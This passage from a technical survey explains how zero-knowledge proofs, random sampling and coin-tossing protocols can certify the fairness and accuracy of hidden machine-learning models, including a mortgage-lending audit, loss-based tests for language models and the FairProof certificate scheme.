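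Computing requirements were the main obstacle in 2024. South and colleagues needed about 3 seconds per case for a random forest or a small image classifier. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, they needed about 46 minutes to prove a single token (a word or piece of a word). They also needed a 219-gigabyte file of parameters for making the proofs. At that rate, 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine, although several machines could split the questions.

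Later researchers have made the proofs faster and built audit procedures around them. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) designed a workflow that tracks the models, data and proofs in each audit. They treat a proof as evidence for the auditor, who decides on legal compliance. They also describe ZKAudit, an earlier system that can check image classifiers and recommendation models for censorship or copyright violations.

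### A fair-lending audit on mortgage data

*ZK-SR117* applies the protocol to bank supervision in the United States. It is named after SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on the risks of using models. The researchers took 409,905 real mortgage applications from 2022, held back 102,477 for testing, and trained a logistic regression on the rest to predict approval from four features: income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. On the test applications, the model's approval rates for white and non-white applicants differed by 0.0653.

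For the audit, they drew 32,768 of the held-back applications and split them into 32 chunks of 1,024. Proving the per-group counts took 3.7 to 4.0 seconds per chunk, and checking all 32 proofs took less than two seconds. The combined counts gave a gap of 0.0624, within 0.0029 of the value on the full held-back set. The model would fail the 0.05 limit that *ZK-SR117* uses as an illustration.

The researchers used chunks because larger proofs did not work. When they summed all the rows in one proof, the running total outgrew the range the circuit could handle, and at 8,192 rows the results were off by 98 per cent on average. Adding the numbers in pairs gave exact results for 64 rows, but with 1,024 rows or more, their software did not finish preparing the circuit within their time limit of at most 280 seconds.

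The drawback of chunks is that the bank publishes 32 sets of counts. *ZK-SR117* calculates that a pass-or-fail proof leaks at most one bit, so ten tests a quarter would leak at most 40 bits a year. That bound does not apply to the mortgage experiment, because it revealed the counts themselves.

In a second experiment, the researchers proved a measure of calibration for the same model on the same 32,768 applications. The proof gave 0.33360 and an ordinary calculation on the same rows gave 0.33397, so rounding in the proof changed the result by only about 0.0004. Each chunk took 14.7 seconds, about four times as long as in the first experiment. With a model this small, sorting and counting the results can take longer than running the model.

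Data cleaning had a much larger effect on the parity gap. One chunk repeatedly failed, and the researchers traced the problem to a single application whose loan-to-value ratio was about 2,900 standard deviations from the average. The value was probably a placeholder code. They then limited every feature to the range between its 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles. The gap on the full held-back set fell from 0.0911 to 0.0653, a change about nine times as large as the 0.0029 difference between the audit and the held-back set. The researchers have not yet tested whether these limits distort the comparison between groups. An auditor should therefore set the cleaning rule in advance, along with the metric, since a bank that could choose the rule afterwards might be able to pick one that gives it the score it wants.

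The experiment covers only part of the design.

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Proofs of the parity gap and of calibration, in chunks | Implemented |
| Published cleaning rule | Implemented |
| Separate commitment to the weights | Designed only |
| Choice of test cases by a public source of randomness | Designed only; the experiment used a fixed published string |
| Commitment to the full pool of applications | Designed only |
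| Proofs of robustness and of changes in the data over time | Designed only |

The missing commitment to the pool is a serious gap because a bank could remove awkward applications before anyone draws the sample. The lack of a separate commitment to the weights is also serious, since the examiner has to rely on a verification key that the bank's software generates from a circuit with the weights built in. The researchers confirmed that a proof from one version of the model fails under another version's key. But an examiner who is not allowed to see the weights cannot regenerate the key, and therefore cannot check that the circuit behind it computes the agreed statistic. South and colleagues' scheme handles this better because the weights are a secret input and their hash appears in the proof.

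The model is also much simpler than many that banks use. The researchers tried to convert a small XGBoost model, a type common in lending, and their software rejected it. Supporting such models would require a custom circuit.

### Language models and the loss

Proofs for language models have become much faster since 2024. Xia and colleagues list zkLLM as taking 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds per token. That model is about 50,000 times larger than the one that took 46 minutes. They also list a company, Attestable, that reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. These figures are only roughly comparable because the systems use different hardware and security settings.

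With a language model, the auditor also has to decide what to count, because there is no decision bit. *zkLLMPoT* uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given text:

> L(θ; S) = − Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it).

Here θ is the committed weights, S is the text, and the sum runs over the tokens the auditor wants to score. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and if the probability is 0.01, it adds 4.6. Developers train models to reduce this loss, and computing it takes only one pass over the text.

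The steps are those of the basic protocol, except that the auditor learns the value of the loss and not only whether it is acceptable. To measure fairness, the auditor sends two sets of text, S₀ and S₁, and the provider proves the difference

> v = L(θ; S₀) − L(θ; S₁).

*zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. The one-time commitment to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. The researchers timed individual operators, such as matrix multiplication and softmax, on synthetic numbers and added up the results according to each model's dimensions, so these times don't cover the full composed proof. For the larger models, they estimated some of the times by interpolation.

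A complete proof could take much longer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports 1,256 seconds for a full proof of TinyLlama (about 1.1 billion parameters) with a context of only eight tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. These systems use different methods, so their times do not show how much composition would add to zkLLMPoT's. Even with no added time, proving 1,000 texts of 512 tokens would take 11 to 16 hours on one graphics processor for the smaller models and about 36 hours for the largest.

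The prover can do less work by proving only a random sample of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, proving seven of the 47 pieces of the TinyLlama run took 277 seconds. The auditor may miss an error, but the chance of catching one rises with the number of wrong pieces.

### Why a loss gap is weak evidence about bias

The loss measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote. Most people who worry about biased language models worry about what the models write, and the loss may not reflect bias in that writing.

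Suppose the insurer uses a language model to write decision letters. The auditor prepares two letters for each group, one that says "approved" and one that says "denied", and scores only that word. For group 0, the model gives "approved" a probability of 0.8 and "denied" a probability of 0.2. For group 1, the probabilities are reversed. The loss for each group is −log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.83, so the gap is zero, although the model is four times as likely to approve a customer from group 0 as one from group 1.

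The auditor could fix the problem here by using only the approval letters. The losses would then be 0.22 and 1.61, and the difference would reveal the bias. But this works because the example has only two possible answers. A real model can word a rejection in thousands of ways, some polite and some insulting, and the loss on a few letters is weak evidence of which wording it will use.

A gap can also appear when the model treats both groups equally. Unusual names are harder to predict than common ones, so letters with unusual names may have a higher loss even if the decisions are the same. The formula in *zkLLMPoT* also adds up the loss over all the scored tokens, so longer texts tend to have a higher total loss. If the model averages a loss of 2 per token on both sets, and one set has 510 scored tokens and the other 500, the gap is 20. To correct for length, the auditor should divide each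 total by its number of scored tokens or use sets with the same number.

A loss gap is more useful when prediction itself matters. If S₀ and S₁ contain ordinary messages in two dialects, a large gap means the model predicts one dialect worse than the other, and it may well serve that dialect's speakers worse too.

### Scoring what a model writes

To certify a score for generated text, the provider has to prove that the committed model wrote the answers, and someone has to judge them.

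The main difficulty in proving that a model wrote an answer is the amount of computation required. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on the tokens before it. South and colleagues prove each token separately, while some newer systems that Xia and colleagues review prove a whole answer at once. The proof also has to cover how the model chooses among likely tokens. This choice is usually random, and a provider that controls the randomness could generate many answers and submit the least offensive. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes the sampling rule in the commitment but is not designed to stop a provider from trying many values of its own random input. In an audit, the auditor could prevent this by supplying the random numbers after the provider has committed to the model.

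Judging the answers is harder, though multiple-choice questions are an easy case because the answer can be a single token, which the proof can count like any other decision. For programming tests, if the provider wants to hide the code its model wrote, the proof also has to cover running that code and checking the result, as South and colleagues point out.

If a model answers in ordinary prose, a proof could score the answers with a formula. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool called zk-nlp-scoring, which computes standard text scores such as BLEU, ROUGE and F1 inside a proof without revealing the answers. These scores mainly measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are poorly suited to detecting bias. For example, if the reference answer is "Your claim has been approved", the answer "Your claim has not been approved" gets a word-level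 F1 score of 0.91 out of 1, even though it means the opposite.

A judge model can take more of the meaning into account. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs to reward models, which developers train to rate answers roughly as people would. A complete proof took 50 seconds for a judge with 1 billion parameters and a 256-token input, and 206 seconds for a judge with 8 billion parameters and a 512-token input. At 206 seconds each, proving the ratings of 1,000 answers would take 57 hours on one graphics processor, plus the time needed to prove that the tested model wrote the answers.

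Rounding also changes some of the judgements. Liao and colleagues compared each original judge with the version used in the proof, on 200 pairs of answers per setting. The two versions preferred the same answer in 93.5 to 99 per cent of pairs, and agreement was lowest for the longest inputs. This may be good enough for ranking answers, but a bias audit may need to detect a difference of a few percentage points. The changed judgements could create or hide such a difference if they affected one group more than the other.

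The proof also doesn't show that the software converted the text into numbers correctly, because it begins after that step. If the answers are secret, a provider could give the judge the numbers for a more polite answer than the one its model wrote. An audit would need an additional proof that the judge's numbers represent the model's actual answer.

Even a complete proof would not show that the judge is fair, and Liao and colleagues do not claim that it would. If the judge rates answers in one dialect lower regardless of their content, the certified gap will include that bias. The auditor would have to compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings for each group before relying on the judge.

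People can judge the answers outside the proof, so that the provider doesn't have to prove anything about a judge model. The provider shows the answers to the auditor's panel, with a proof that the committed model produced them, and the panel labels each one. An auditor who can see the labels can count them without cryptography. If the labels have to stay private, the panel can sign them and the provider can prove the totals. The result still depends on who sits on the panel.

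Showing the auditor the answers seems the better choice for a chatbot that anyone can use, because a few thousand answers reveal little that the public could not already obtain. Putting the judge inside the proof makes more sense when the answers are confidential, as they would be if the audit used real letters to the insurer's customers.

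## From a test set to the population

Every proof in the previous section concerns a list of test cases. The insurer's customers are not on that list, so a proof protects them only if the model treats their claims much as it treated the test claims. A dishonest provider can make the model treat customers' claims differently.

### When the provider knows the cases in advance

Suppose the auditor publishes 1,000 claims with the correct decisions before the insurer builds its model. The insurer could then build a model that recognises those claims, decides them correctly and denies almost everything else. It could commit to this model and prove a near-perfect score. The auditor would be right to accept the proof, because the statement it proves is true, but that statement covers only those 1,000 claims.

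In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Luck and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour on an audit set can differ from its behaviour on fresh cases. They used six standard datasets from fairness research, including the COMPAS data and census records on employment. They held back 30 per cent of each dataset as fresh cases, representing future customers, and gave the provider an audit set of 1,000 other records (500 for the smallest dataset). The provider chose its training data based on the audit set, then trained a decision tree on that data in the ordinary way. One of the resulting models was over 99 per cent accurate on the audit set but under 30 per cent accurate on fresh cases, which is worse than a coin toss.

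The fairness results differed just as much between the audit set and fresh cases. On three of the datasets, with sex as the protected attribute, the demographic parity gap rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A gap of 1 means the model approves everyone of one sex and nobody of the other.

A real insurer would probably have more use for a model that denies claims than for one that is wrong as often as possible. In a further experiment, Luck and colleagues trained models on the employment records to deny as many cases as possible outside the audit set. The most extreme models denied about as many cases in the audit set as an honestly trained model would, but denied nearly all fresh cases. They were still about 60 per cent accurate on fresh cases, because denial was the correct decision in about that share of them.

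The attacks also worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit set. They are easiest with decision trees, which can memorise individual records exactly, but a modified version also worked with XGBoost on three datasets. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and the effect is smaller. Over ten runs on the employment records, the networks averaged 88.8 per cent on the audit set and 69.8 per cent on fresh cases. That would still mislead an auditor who had asked for 85 per cent. The experiments did not include language models.

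A proof of training would not expose these models, since each one did result from running the stated procedure on the committed data. The auditor might therefore also ask for proof that the training data resemble the audit set. Luck and colleagues tried two standard statistical tests for this, Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares spreads. At the usual setting, such tests wrongly flag about 5 per cent of honest datasets, but they flagged none of the forged ones. The forged data matched the audit set more closely than honest data did. An auditor might find that suspicious, but a provider could loosen the match and accept a higher risk of failing the audit. Luck and colleagues also prove that a provider can get past a broad family of tests based on summaries such as averages. They leave open whether some other kind of test would catch the forgery, though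 they doubt it.

### Nine published schemes

Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020) already recognized the danger of known test data in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, treating test data that only the tester holds and public test data as separate problems. Many later designers of proof systems were less careful. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed to this danger.

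Three of the six, including zkDT, prove accuracy. Their papers don't specify when the provider learns the audit set and suggest using public datasets, which a provider can study for as long as it likes. The safety of these schemes depends on how an auditor uses them.

The other three are exposed by design because the provider supplies the data. One certifies that a private training procedure was followed, which concerns training history. Another, Confidential-PROFITT, checks the fairness of a decision tree on the provider's own training records and assumes that the provider commits to the true records. In *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025), the provider generates artificial records from its training data and gives them to the auditor with the model's decisions. The auditor doesn't have to collect any data, but the scheme uses no cryptography to tie the decisions to the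 model, so the provider can report fairer decisions than the model made. Adding proofs of training and inference would prevent this, but the provider would still know the test data before settling on a model.

Three schemes resist the attack. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) proposes one for checking a model's accuracy. The provider commits to the model, the client commits to a test set, and both deposit money. The client then reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. The other two schemes, FairProof and OATH, rely on cases that customers submit while the model is in use. The OATH paper, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, cites possible misconduct by the provider as one reason to distrust certificates based on a fixed dataset.

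Luck and colleagues say explicitly that this does not mean the cryptography in the six schemes is faulty. Even the three resistant schemes have formal guarantees only for the cases they check, so an auditor needs an additional argument to draw a conclusion about the population.

### Commit, then sample, then prove

The basic protocol in the previous section correctly puts the commitment before the test cases. Luck and colleagues' repair also requires the auditor to draw the n cases at random from the population after receiving the commitment. They define what the auditor should get from this protocol and prove that the auditor gets it.

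A sample never measures an error rate exactly, so the definition allows a margin δ. Let t be the highest error rate that the auditor considers acceptable. For accuracy, three conditions matter:

| | Condition |
|---|---|
| Goal | err(h) ≤ t |
| Test that the provider proves | at most (t + δ)n errors on the n cases |
| Guarantee if the provider passes | err(h) ≤ t + 2δ |

A model that meets the goal should pass, and a model that violates the guarantee should fail. A model with an error rate between t and t + 2δ may pass or fail.

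Let p₁ be the largest chance that a model meeting the goal fails the test because the sample was unusually hard. Let p₂ be the largest chance that a model violating the guarantee passes because the sample was unusually easy. By the theorem, with any secure commitment scheme and any secure zero-knowledge proof system, an honest provider whose model meets the goal fails with probability at most p₁. A cheating provider who has no model that satisfies the guarantee passes with probability at most p₂ plus the small error of the proof system.

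Other models with the same fingerprint probably exist, although nobody can feasibly find them. If each fingerprint matched only one model, the commitment would fix the model before the auditor drew the cases. The cases would then be independent of the model, and a bad model would pass with probability at most p₂. To handle shared fingerprints, the full proof uses the extractor, the imaginary algorithm that recovers the hidden model from a successful prover. The extractor is run once, then again with a fresh sample. If both runs produce the same model, that model has passed on cases drawn after it was known, which a bad model rarely does. If they produce different models, the extractor has found two models with one fingerprint, which the binding property makes infeasible.

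The theorem holds for any secure proof system, so the repair needs no new cryptography. Luck and colleagues note that zkDT and the other two accuracy schemes could supply the proof without modification.

However, the auditor can use each set of cases only once, because the provider has seen them by the end of the audit, and they are then no better than a public benchmark for testing its next model. The auditor can collect new cases every time, or test the model on real customers' cases as they arrive. A third option is secure multi-party computation, a family of methods that let two sides compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. This would keep the cases hidden even during the audit, but it requires more computation.

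### How many cases are enough

The theorem is useful only if p₁ and p₂ are small, which depends on n. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the model gets case i wrong and 0 otherwise. Because the auditor drew the cases after the commitment, the Zᵢ are independent, and each has mean p = err(h). Let p̂ be the share of errors in the sample.

For any s > 0, the sample overstates the error rate by δ or more exactly when e^(sΣ(Zᵢ − p)) is at least e^(snδ). The probability that a positive quantity reaches a level c is at most its average divided by c (Markov's inequality). Independence lets us multiply the averages for the n cases, so

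> Pr[p̂ − p ≥ δ] ≤ e^(−snδ) · (E[e^(s(Z − p))])ⁿ.

Now consider a single case. The logarithm of E[e^(s(Z − p))] is zero at s = 0, and so is its slope. Its second derivative is always the variance of some yes-or-no variable, which cannot exceed 1/4. The logarithm is therefore at most s²/8, and the right-hand side is at most exp(−snδ + ns²/8). Choosing s = 4δ makes this as small as possible, namely exp(−2nδ²). The same reasoning covers samples that understate the error rate, and adding the two gives Hoeffding's inequality:

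> Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ δ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nδ²).

A model that meets the goal can fail only if the sample is off by more than δ, and a model that violates the guarantee can pass only if the sample is off by at least δ in the other direction. Both p₁ and p₂ are therefore at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). For a goal of 5 per cent, the numbers look like this:

| Cases n | Margin δ | Test: observed error at most | Guarantee: true error at most | Bound on p₁ and p₂ |
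|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 11.2% | 17.4% | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 7% | 9% | 0.0007 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 6% | 7% | 0.0007 |

The last two rows have the same bound because 2nδ² is 8 in both. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases to keep the same bound. For the insurer's three claims from the first section, the formula gives no useful guarantee.

A failure probability of 0.0007 is small for an audit but very large for cryptography. A provider could not forge the proof itself in any realistic number of attempts. But under this bound, a provider who entered a bad model in 1,000 separate audits could have roughly an even chance of passing at least one. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a smaller failure probability in each.

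The bound is also conservative, because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of 50 per cent. At error rates below 10 per cent, samples vary much less, and a normal approximation suggests that a little over 2,000 cases would separate a 5 per cent error rate from a 9 per cent one as reliably as the formula guarantees for 10,000. Couteau and colleagues point out that even fewer cases are needed if the provider claims that its model makes no errors and the auditor rejects it at the first error. A model with an error rate above g then passes with probability at most (1 − g)ⁿ, so about 690 cases are enough to rule out an error rate above 1 per cent, with a failure probability of 0.001.

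For language models, the number of cases can be a serious obstacle. At the speeds *zkLLMPoT* reports for its smaller models, 10,000 texts would take about five to seven days on one graphics processor. The formula also assumes that each case contributes a number between 0 and 1. A model's loss on a text has no upper limit, so a few texts that the model predicts very badly can dominate the average. To get a guarantee about the population, an auditor would have to cap the loss per text and certify the capped average.

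### Small groups need large samples

A parity gap involves two measured rates, and both can be off. Luck and colleagues therefore allow twice the margin. If the auditor wants a gap of at most t, the provider has to show an observed gap of at most t + 2δ, and the guarantee is a true gap of at most t + 4δ. Both failure probabilities are at most

> 4·exp(−2mδ²),

where m is the number of people in the smaller group. With 10,000 people in that group and a margin of 0.02, a goal of 0.05 leads to a guarantee of only 0.13. It makes no difference how many people the larger group contains. If the smaller group is 1 per cent of the population, the auditor needs about a million random records to find 10,000 of its members.

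Audits of many subgroups, like those that Kearns and colleagues recommend, need even more data. Suppose there are 20 subgroups, and the auditor wants every subgroup's approval rate to within 0.05, with at most a 1 per cent chance that any of the 20 is further off. The chance that at least one estimate fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances, so the auditor needs

> 20 · 2·exp(−2m · 0.05²) ≤ 0.01.

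This gives m ≥ ln(4,000)/0.005, or about 1,660 people in each subgroup. If a subgroup makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, the auditor has to draw about 1.7 million random records to find that many of its members. Even then, a comparison between two subgroups could be off by as much as 0.10.

The size of the rarest subgroup matters far more than the number of subgroups. Going from 20 subgroups to 1,000 raises the number of people needed in each from about 1,660 to about 2,440, because that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups.

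For a simple model, collecting the data is harder than producing the proof. At the speed of *ZK-SR117*'s mortgage audit, proving the group counts for 1.7 million applications would take less than two hours, but a small bank could need many years to collect that many fresh applications.

An auditor can save most of this effort by sampling each subgroup separately. Twenty subgroups that don't overlap would need about 33,000 people in total. But the auditor needs a way to find members of rare subgroups, such as a register that records the protected attributes, and in many places no such register exists or the auditor isn't allowed to use it. The auditor could instead settle for a weaker guarantee, for example by using Kearns and colleagues' weighted measure, which is much easier to estimate because it gives very small subgroups little weight.

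### Cases that neither side controls

In Luck and colleagues' protocol, the auditor draws the cases alone. The provider has to trust that the draw was fair, since a hostile auditor could pick the hardest cases. The public also has to trust the auditor, since one friendly to the provider might leak the cases early. In *ZK-SR117*'s experiment, a fixed published string determined the sample, so a bank that had the string before training could have worked out which applications the audit would use.

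Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *AudiFair*, address both problems by having the two sides generate the test data together. Three of them also worked on the attacks described above. Their system combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, a method for producing a random number that neither side can steer. In its textbook form, it works as follows:

1. The provider picks a random number and sends a commitment to it.
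2. The auditor picks a random number and sends it openly.
3. The provider opens its commitment, and the two sides add the numbers together, modulo some fixed limit.

Each side had to choose its number without seeing the other's, so the sum is random if at least one side chose at random. A provider who dislikes the result can still refuse to open its commitment, so the auditor has to treat a refusal as a failed audit. If the provider has already committed to its model, test data that depend on the sum cannot have influenced the model.

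*AudiFair* takes 42 seconds to produce a proof and 2 seconds to check it for an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 3 and a test set of 10,000 samples with 10 features each. Masserova and colleagues also tested decision trees and neural networks. The whole audit takes place before the model goes into use and involves no real customers, unlike audits under schemes such as OATH.

If the 10,000 samples split evenly between two groups, the formula for parity puts the true gap within about 0.058 of the observed one, with a failure probability of 0.001. That is precise enough to catch a model with a gap near 1, like the ones in Luck and colleagues' experiments, but not to distinguish a gap of 0.05 from a gap of 0.08. The true gap here is the gap on the distribution that produces the test data, which may differ from that of the insurer's actual customers.

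### Letting the provider do most of the evaluation

Couteau and colleagues ask how much of the auditor's work the provider can take over. They study interactive proofs of proximity, in which the auditor inspects only a small part of the data and becomes confident that a claim is approximately true. They treat the effort of collecting a case from the population separately from the effort of evaluating it, which means running the model on the case and judging the answer. Evaluating a case can take much more effort than collecting it when experts do the judging.

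As before, g is the difference between the auditor's two tolerances for an error in the stated rate. The simplest protocol has four steps.

1. The auditor collects about 42.4/g² fresh cases and sends them to the provider.
2. The provider evaluates all of them and returns every result.
3. The auditor checks that the average of these results is close to the rate that the provider claimed.
4. The auditor picks some of the cases at random, evaluates them itself and compares.

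The number in step 1 comes from Hoeffding's inequality and keeps the sample's average within g/4 of the population's with 99 per cent probability. In that case, a provider whose claimed rate is too far from the truth can pass step 3 only by misreporting more than a fraction g/4 of the results. The probability that the auditor misses every false result in k random checks is at most (1 − g/4)ᵏ, which is below 1 per cent once k reaches about 18.4/g.

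With g = 0.02, the auditor needs about 106,000 fresh cases but must evaluate only about 920 of them. If an expert takes five minutes to judge a chatbot's answer, this reduces the auditor's work from more than 8,800 hours to 77. The provider still has to pay for the rest of the evaluation, which seems reasonable because the provider wants the certificate. Couteau and colleagues also give a version with shorter messages, in which the provider sends totals and the auditor follows a random path down to individual results.

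An audit needs more fresh cases and more evaluations when the two sides' expert panels disagree. If the panels give different yes-or-no judgements on a fraction ρ of cases, the number of fresh cases grows in proportion to 1/(g − 2ρ)², and the number of evaluations by the auditor in proportion to g/(g − 2ρ)². For example, if the panels disagree on 2 per cent of cases, an audit with g = 0.06 needs about as many fresh cases as one with g = 0.02 and perfect agreement, and about three times as many evaluations.

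The saving matters mainly when people must judge the cases. When a computer can evaluate every case, a zero-knowledge proof guarantees that the provider did so correctly, so the auditor has nothing to spot-check. The two methods work well together for a chatbot, because the provider can prove that the committed model wrote the answers and the auditor's experts can recheck a small random share of the provider's labels.

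Couteau and colleagues prove that even with the provider's help, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² fresh cases, however many messages the two exchange, as long as the rates in question are not close to 0 or 1. They compare two populations in which the model's error rates differ by 2g. In the worse population, a dishonest provider can send exactly the messages an honest one would send in the better population. The auditor can then tell the populations apart only from its own cases, and a few cases are not enough to distinguish such similar rates. The theorem shows how the number of cases grows as g shrinks, but it leaves a wide range for the number itself. For g = 0.02 and error rates between 25 and 75 per cent, it requires only about 300 cases, so a protocol that needs far fewer than 106,000 may be possible.

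### Synthetic test cases

The auditor can avoid collecting real cases by using a generator, a program that turns a random number into an artificial test case. Anyone with the program and the random number can recreate the case. The auditor then generates only the cases it checks itself, and the provider generates and evaluates the rest. This reduces the auditor's work, both in obtaining cases and in checking them, to the order of 1/g.

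A generator also lets many auditors share one test set, if a public lottery draw supplies the random numbers after the model, the generator and the evaluation rules are final. The provider evaluates its model on the generated cases once, and each auditor then spot-checks the results separately. The auditors must keep their spot-checks secret until the provider has reported its results. With g = 0.02, the test set needs about 106,000 cases to support one rule and about 198,000 to support 100 rules. Real cases could replace generated ones only if everyone trusted one party to collect them and to publish them after the provider had finalized its model.

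Privacy is another reason to use synthetic data. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating test records with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide the influence of any one person's record. It compares fairness measures on synthetic and real versions of three datasets, including COMPAS. Such comparisons are needed because the noise may distort the differences the auditor wants to measure, especially in small groups.

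All these savings depend on the assumption that the generated cases resemble real ones. Couteau and colleagues express it with the total variation distance τ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If τ is 0.01, the model's error rate on real cases is within one percentage point of its error rate on generated cases. For a rate within a group that makes up a share b of the generated cases, the difference can be as large as

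> 2τ/(b − τ).

With τ = 0.01, this is 0.22 for a group that makes up 10 per cent of the cases and 0.5 for one at 5 per cent. For the subgroup that makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, keeping the difference below 0.05 would require a τ of about 0.00002. Generators also tend to represent minorities poorly, so synthetic data are least reliable for the groups that are most expensive to sample.

The protocol does not establish τ. Couteau and colleagues call this a separate statistical problem, which may require many real samples. An auditor could skip τ and check only that one model's error rate is the same on real and generated cases, but a real sample large enough for that comparison is also large enough to measure the error rate directly, without the generator. Validating a generator makes more sense if auditors can use it for many models, though matching error rates on one model are weak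 evidence that they will match on the next.

If the generator is public before training, a dishonest provider can look for features that distinguish generated claims from real ones and build a model that behaves well only on the generated ones. Committing to the model before the lottery draw does not prevent this, because the provider does not need to know the individual cases. Couteau and colleagues mention reports of model owners who similarly fitted their models to an unrepresentative test distribution. The auditor can make this harder by first publishing only a commitment to the generator, then revealing the program after the provider has committed to its model.

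## Proving fairness from the weights, without a test set

A provider can do without fresh test cases by using the weights to calculate a limit on what the model can do. It then proves in zero knowledge that it calculated the limit correctly from the committed weights. The limit can cover every input in a region, or even every possible input, and a dishonest provider has no audit set to study in advance.

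### A linear score

Suppose the insurer adds the claimant's group a, which is 0 or 1, to its two-weight model:

> score = 2x₁ − x₂ + w₃a.

Changing a from 0 to 1 changes the score by exactly w₃, whatever the other features are. A proof that the hidden w₃ lies between −c and c therefore shows that group membership can shift the score of any possible claim by at most c. The proof needs only one table lookup.

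If w₃ is −3, the group changes the decision for claims that score at least 0 but less than 3 in group 0. Claim C from the first section scores 1 in group 0 and −2 in group 1, so the insurer approves it only for group 0. Claim A scores 5 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, so the insurer approves it for both. If w₃ is 0, the group never changes a decision.

Suppose the insurer sets w₃ to 0 and adds a postcode feature, which is 1 for claimants from one part of town and 0 for everyone else, with a weight of −3. Ninety per cent of group 1 and 10 per cent of group 0 live in that part of town. If all claims otherwise match claim C, the insurer approves 90 per cent of claims from group 0 and 10 per cent from group 1. The demographic parity gap is 0.8, yet the insurer can still prove that group membership has zero weight in the model.

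The auditor could demand a small weight on the postcode too, but the insurer may have a good reason to use it, such as flood risk. Other features, such as a claimant's job or car, may also correlate with the group.

### A certificate for each customer

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, apply the same idea to small neural networks. They use a local form of individual fairness, which covers one customer at a time. For a customer with features x\*, the model f is fair within a distance ε if

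> f(x) = f(x\*) for every x whose non-sensitive features are within ε of those of x\*.

The sensitive features of x can take any value. The certificate gives the customer an ε for which the provider has proved this, and a larger ε is a stronger guarantee.

To find ε, the provider fixes the sensitive features at one combination of values and measures how far the other features can move before the decision changes. It repeats this for every combination and keeps the smallest distance. In the linear model with w₃ = −3, the distance is the absolute value of the score divided by √(2² + 1²). For claim A, this gives 2.24 in group 0 and 0.89 in group 1, so ε is 0.89.

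Neural networks need a search. In a network that uses ReLU, each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of "on" and "off" neurons, the whole network is a linear function. The patterns therefore divide the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides. FairProof adapts an existing algorithm called GeoCert to search them:

1. Find the region that contains the customer and measure the distance to each of its sides.
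2. Take the nearest side that the search has not yet examined.
3. If that side lies on the boundary between two decisions, stop and report its distance.
4. Otherwise, enter the region on the other side, measure the distances to its sides and return to step 2.

Proving the exact distance to a side would take a lot of computation, so FairProof measures the distance to the infinite plane that contains the side. This is never more than the true distance, so the reported ε may be too small but not too large.

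The proof shows that the first region contains the customer and follows from the committed weights. It also shows that the distances are correct, that each step crosses into a true neighbour, and that the search took the sides in order and ended at a real decision boundary. A further check confirms that the customer's decision came from the same committed model.

However, the published pseudocode seems to take the smallest distance over all the sensitive values without the necessary check that the decision at x\* is the same for each of them. For claim C, the distances are 0.45 in group 0 and 0.89 in group 1, so the procedure would return 0.45. The correct value is 0, because the insurer approves the claim in one group and denies it in the other. The provider can fix this by also proving that the decisions match, which takes one run of the model for each combination of sensitive values.

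Even with this repair, the certificate shows whether decisions are consistent, not whether they are right. A model that denies everyone counts as fair at any distance. The postcode problem also remains. When the model uses the postcode, claim C is 0.27 from the decision boundary, but the same claim from the other part of town is 1 away from C, so the certificate does not cover that comparison unless the auditor lists the postcode as a sensitive feature.

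Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of two to eight neurons each. Proving took an average of 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per customer, plus 0.7 to 3.6 minutes for the parts that the provider can prepare in advance. Customers can check their certificates in seconds. A provider making proofs one after another would need 8 to 34 days for 10,000 customers, not counting the advance preparation.

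### Why exact answers do not scale

Before using the model, the provider also has to find a point inside every region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhong and colleagues tried FairProof on a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has 20 neurons per hidden layer. They wrote their own version of the preparation step because the original was never released. Preparation took 32 minutes. Four of the five proofs then ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the fifth exceeded the machine's 512-gigabyte memory limit.

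Better software would help, but the underlying problem is hard. Looking for a similar person who gets a different decision is a case of the reachability problem, which is to determine whether any input in a given range makes a network produce an output in a given range. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains how to solve this problem by guessing which ReLU neurons are on. Each guess leaves a set of linear conditions that a computer can solve quickly, but 40 neurons have about a trillion on-off patterns.

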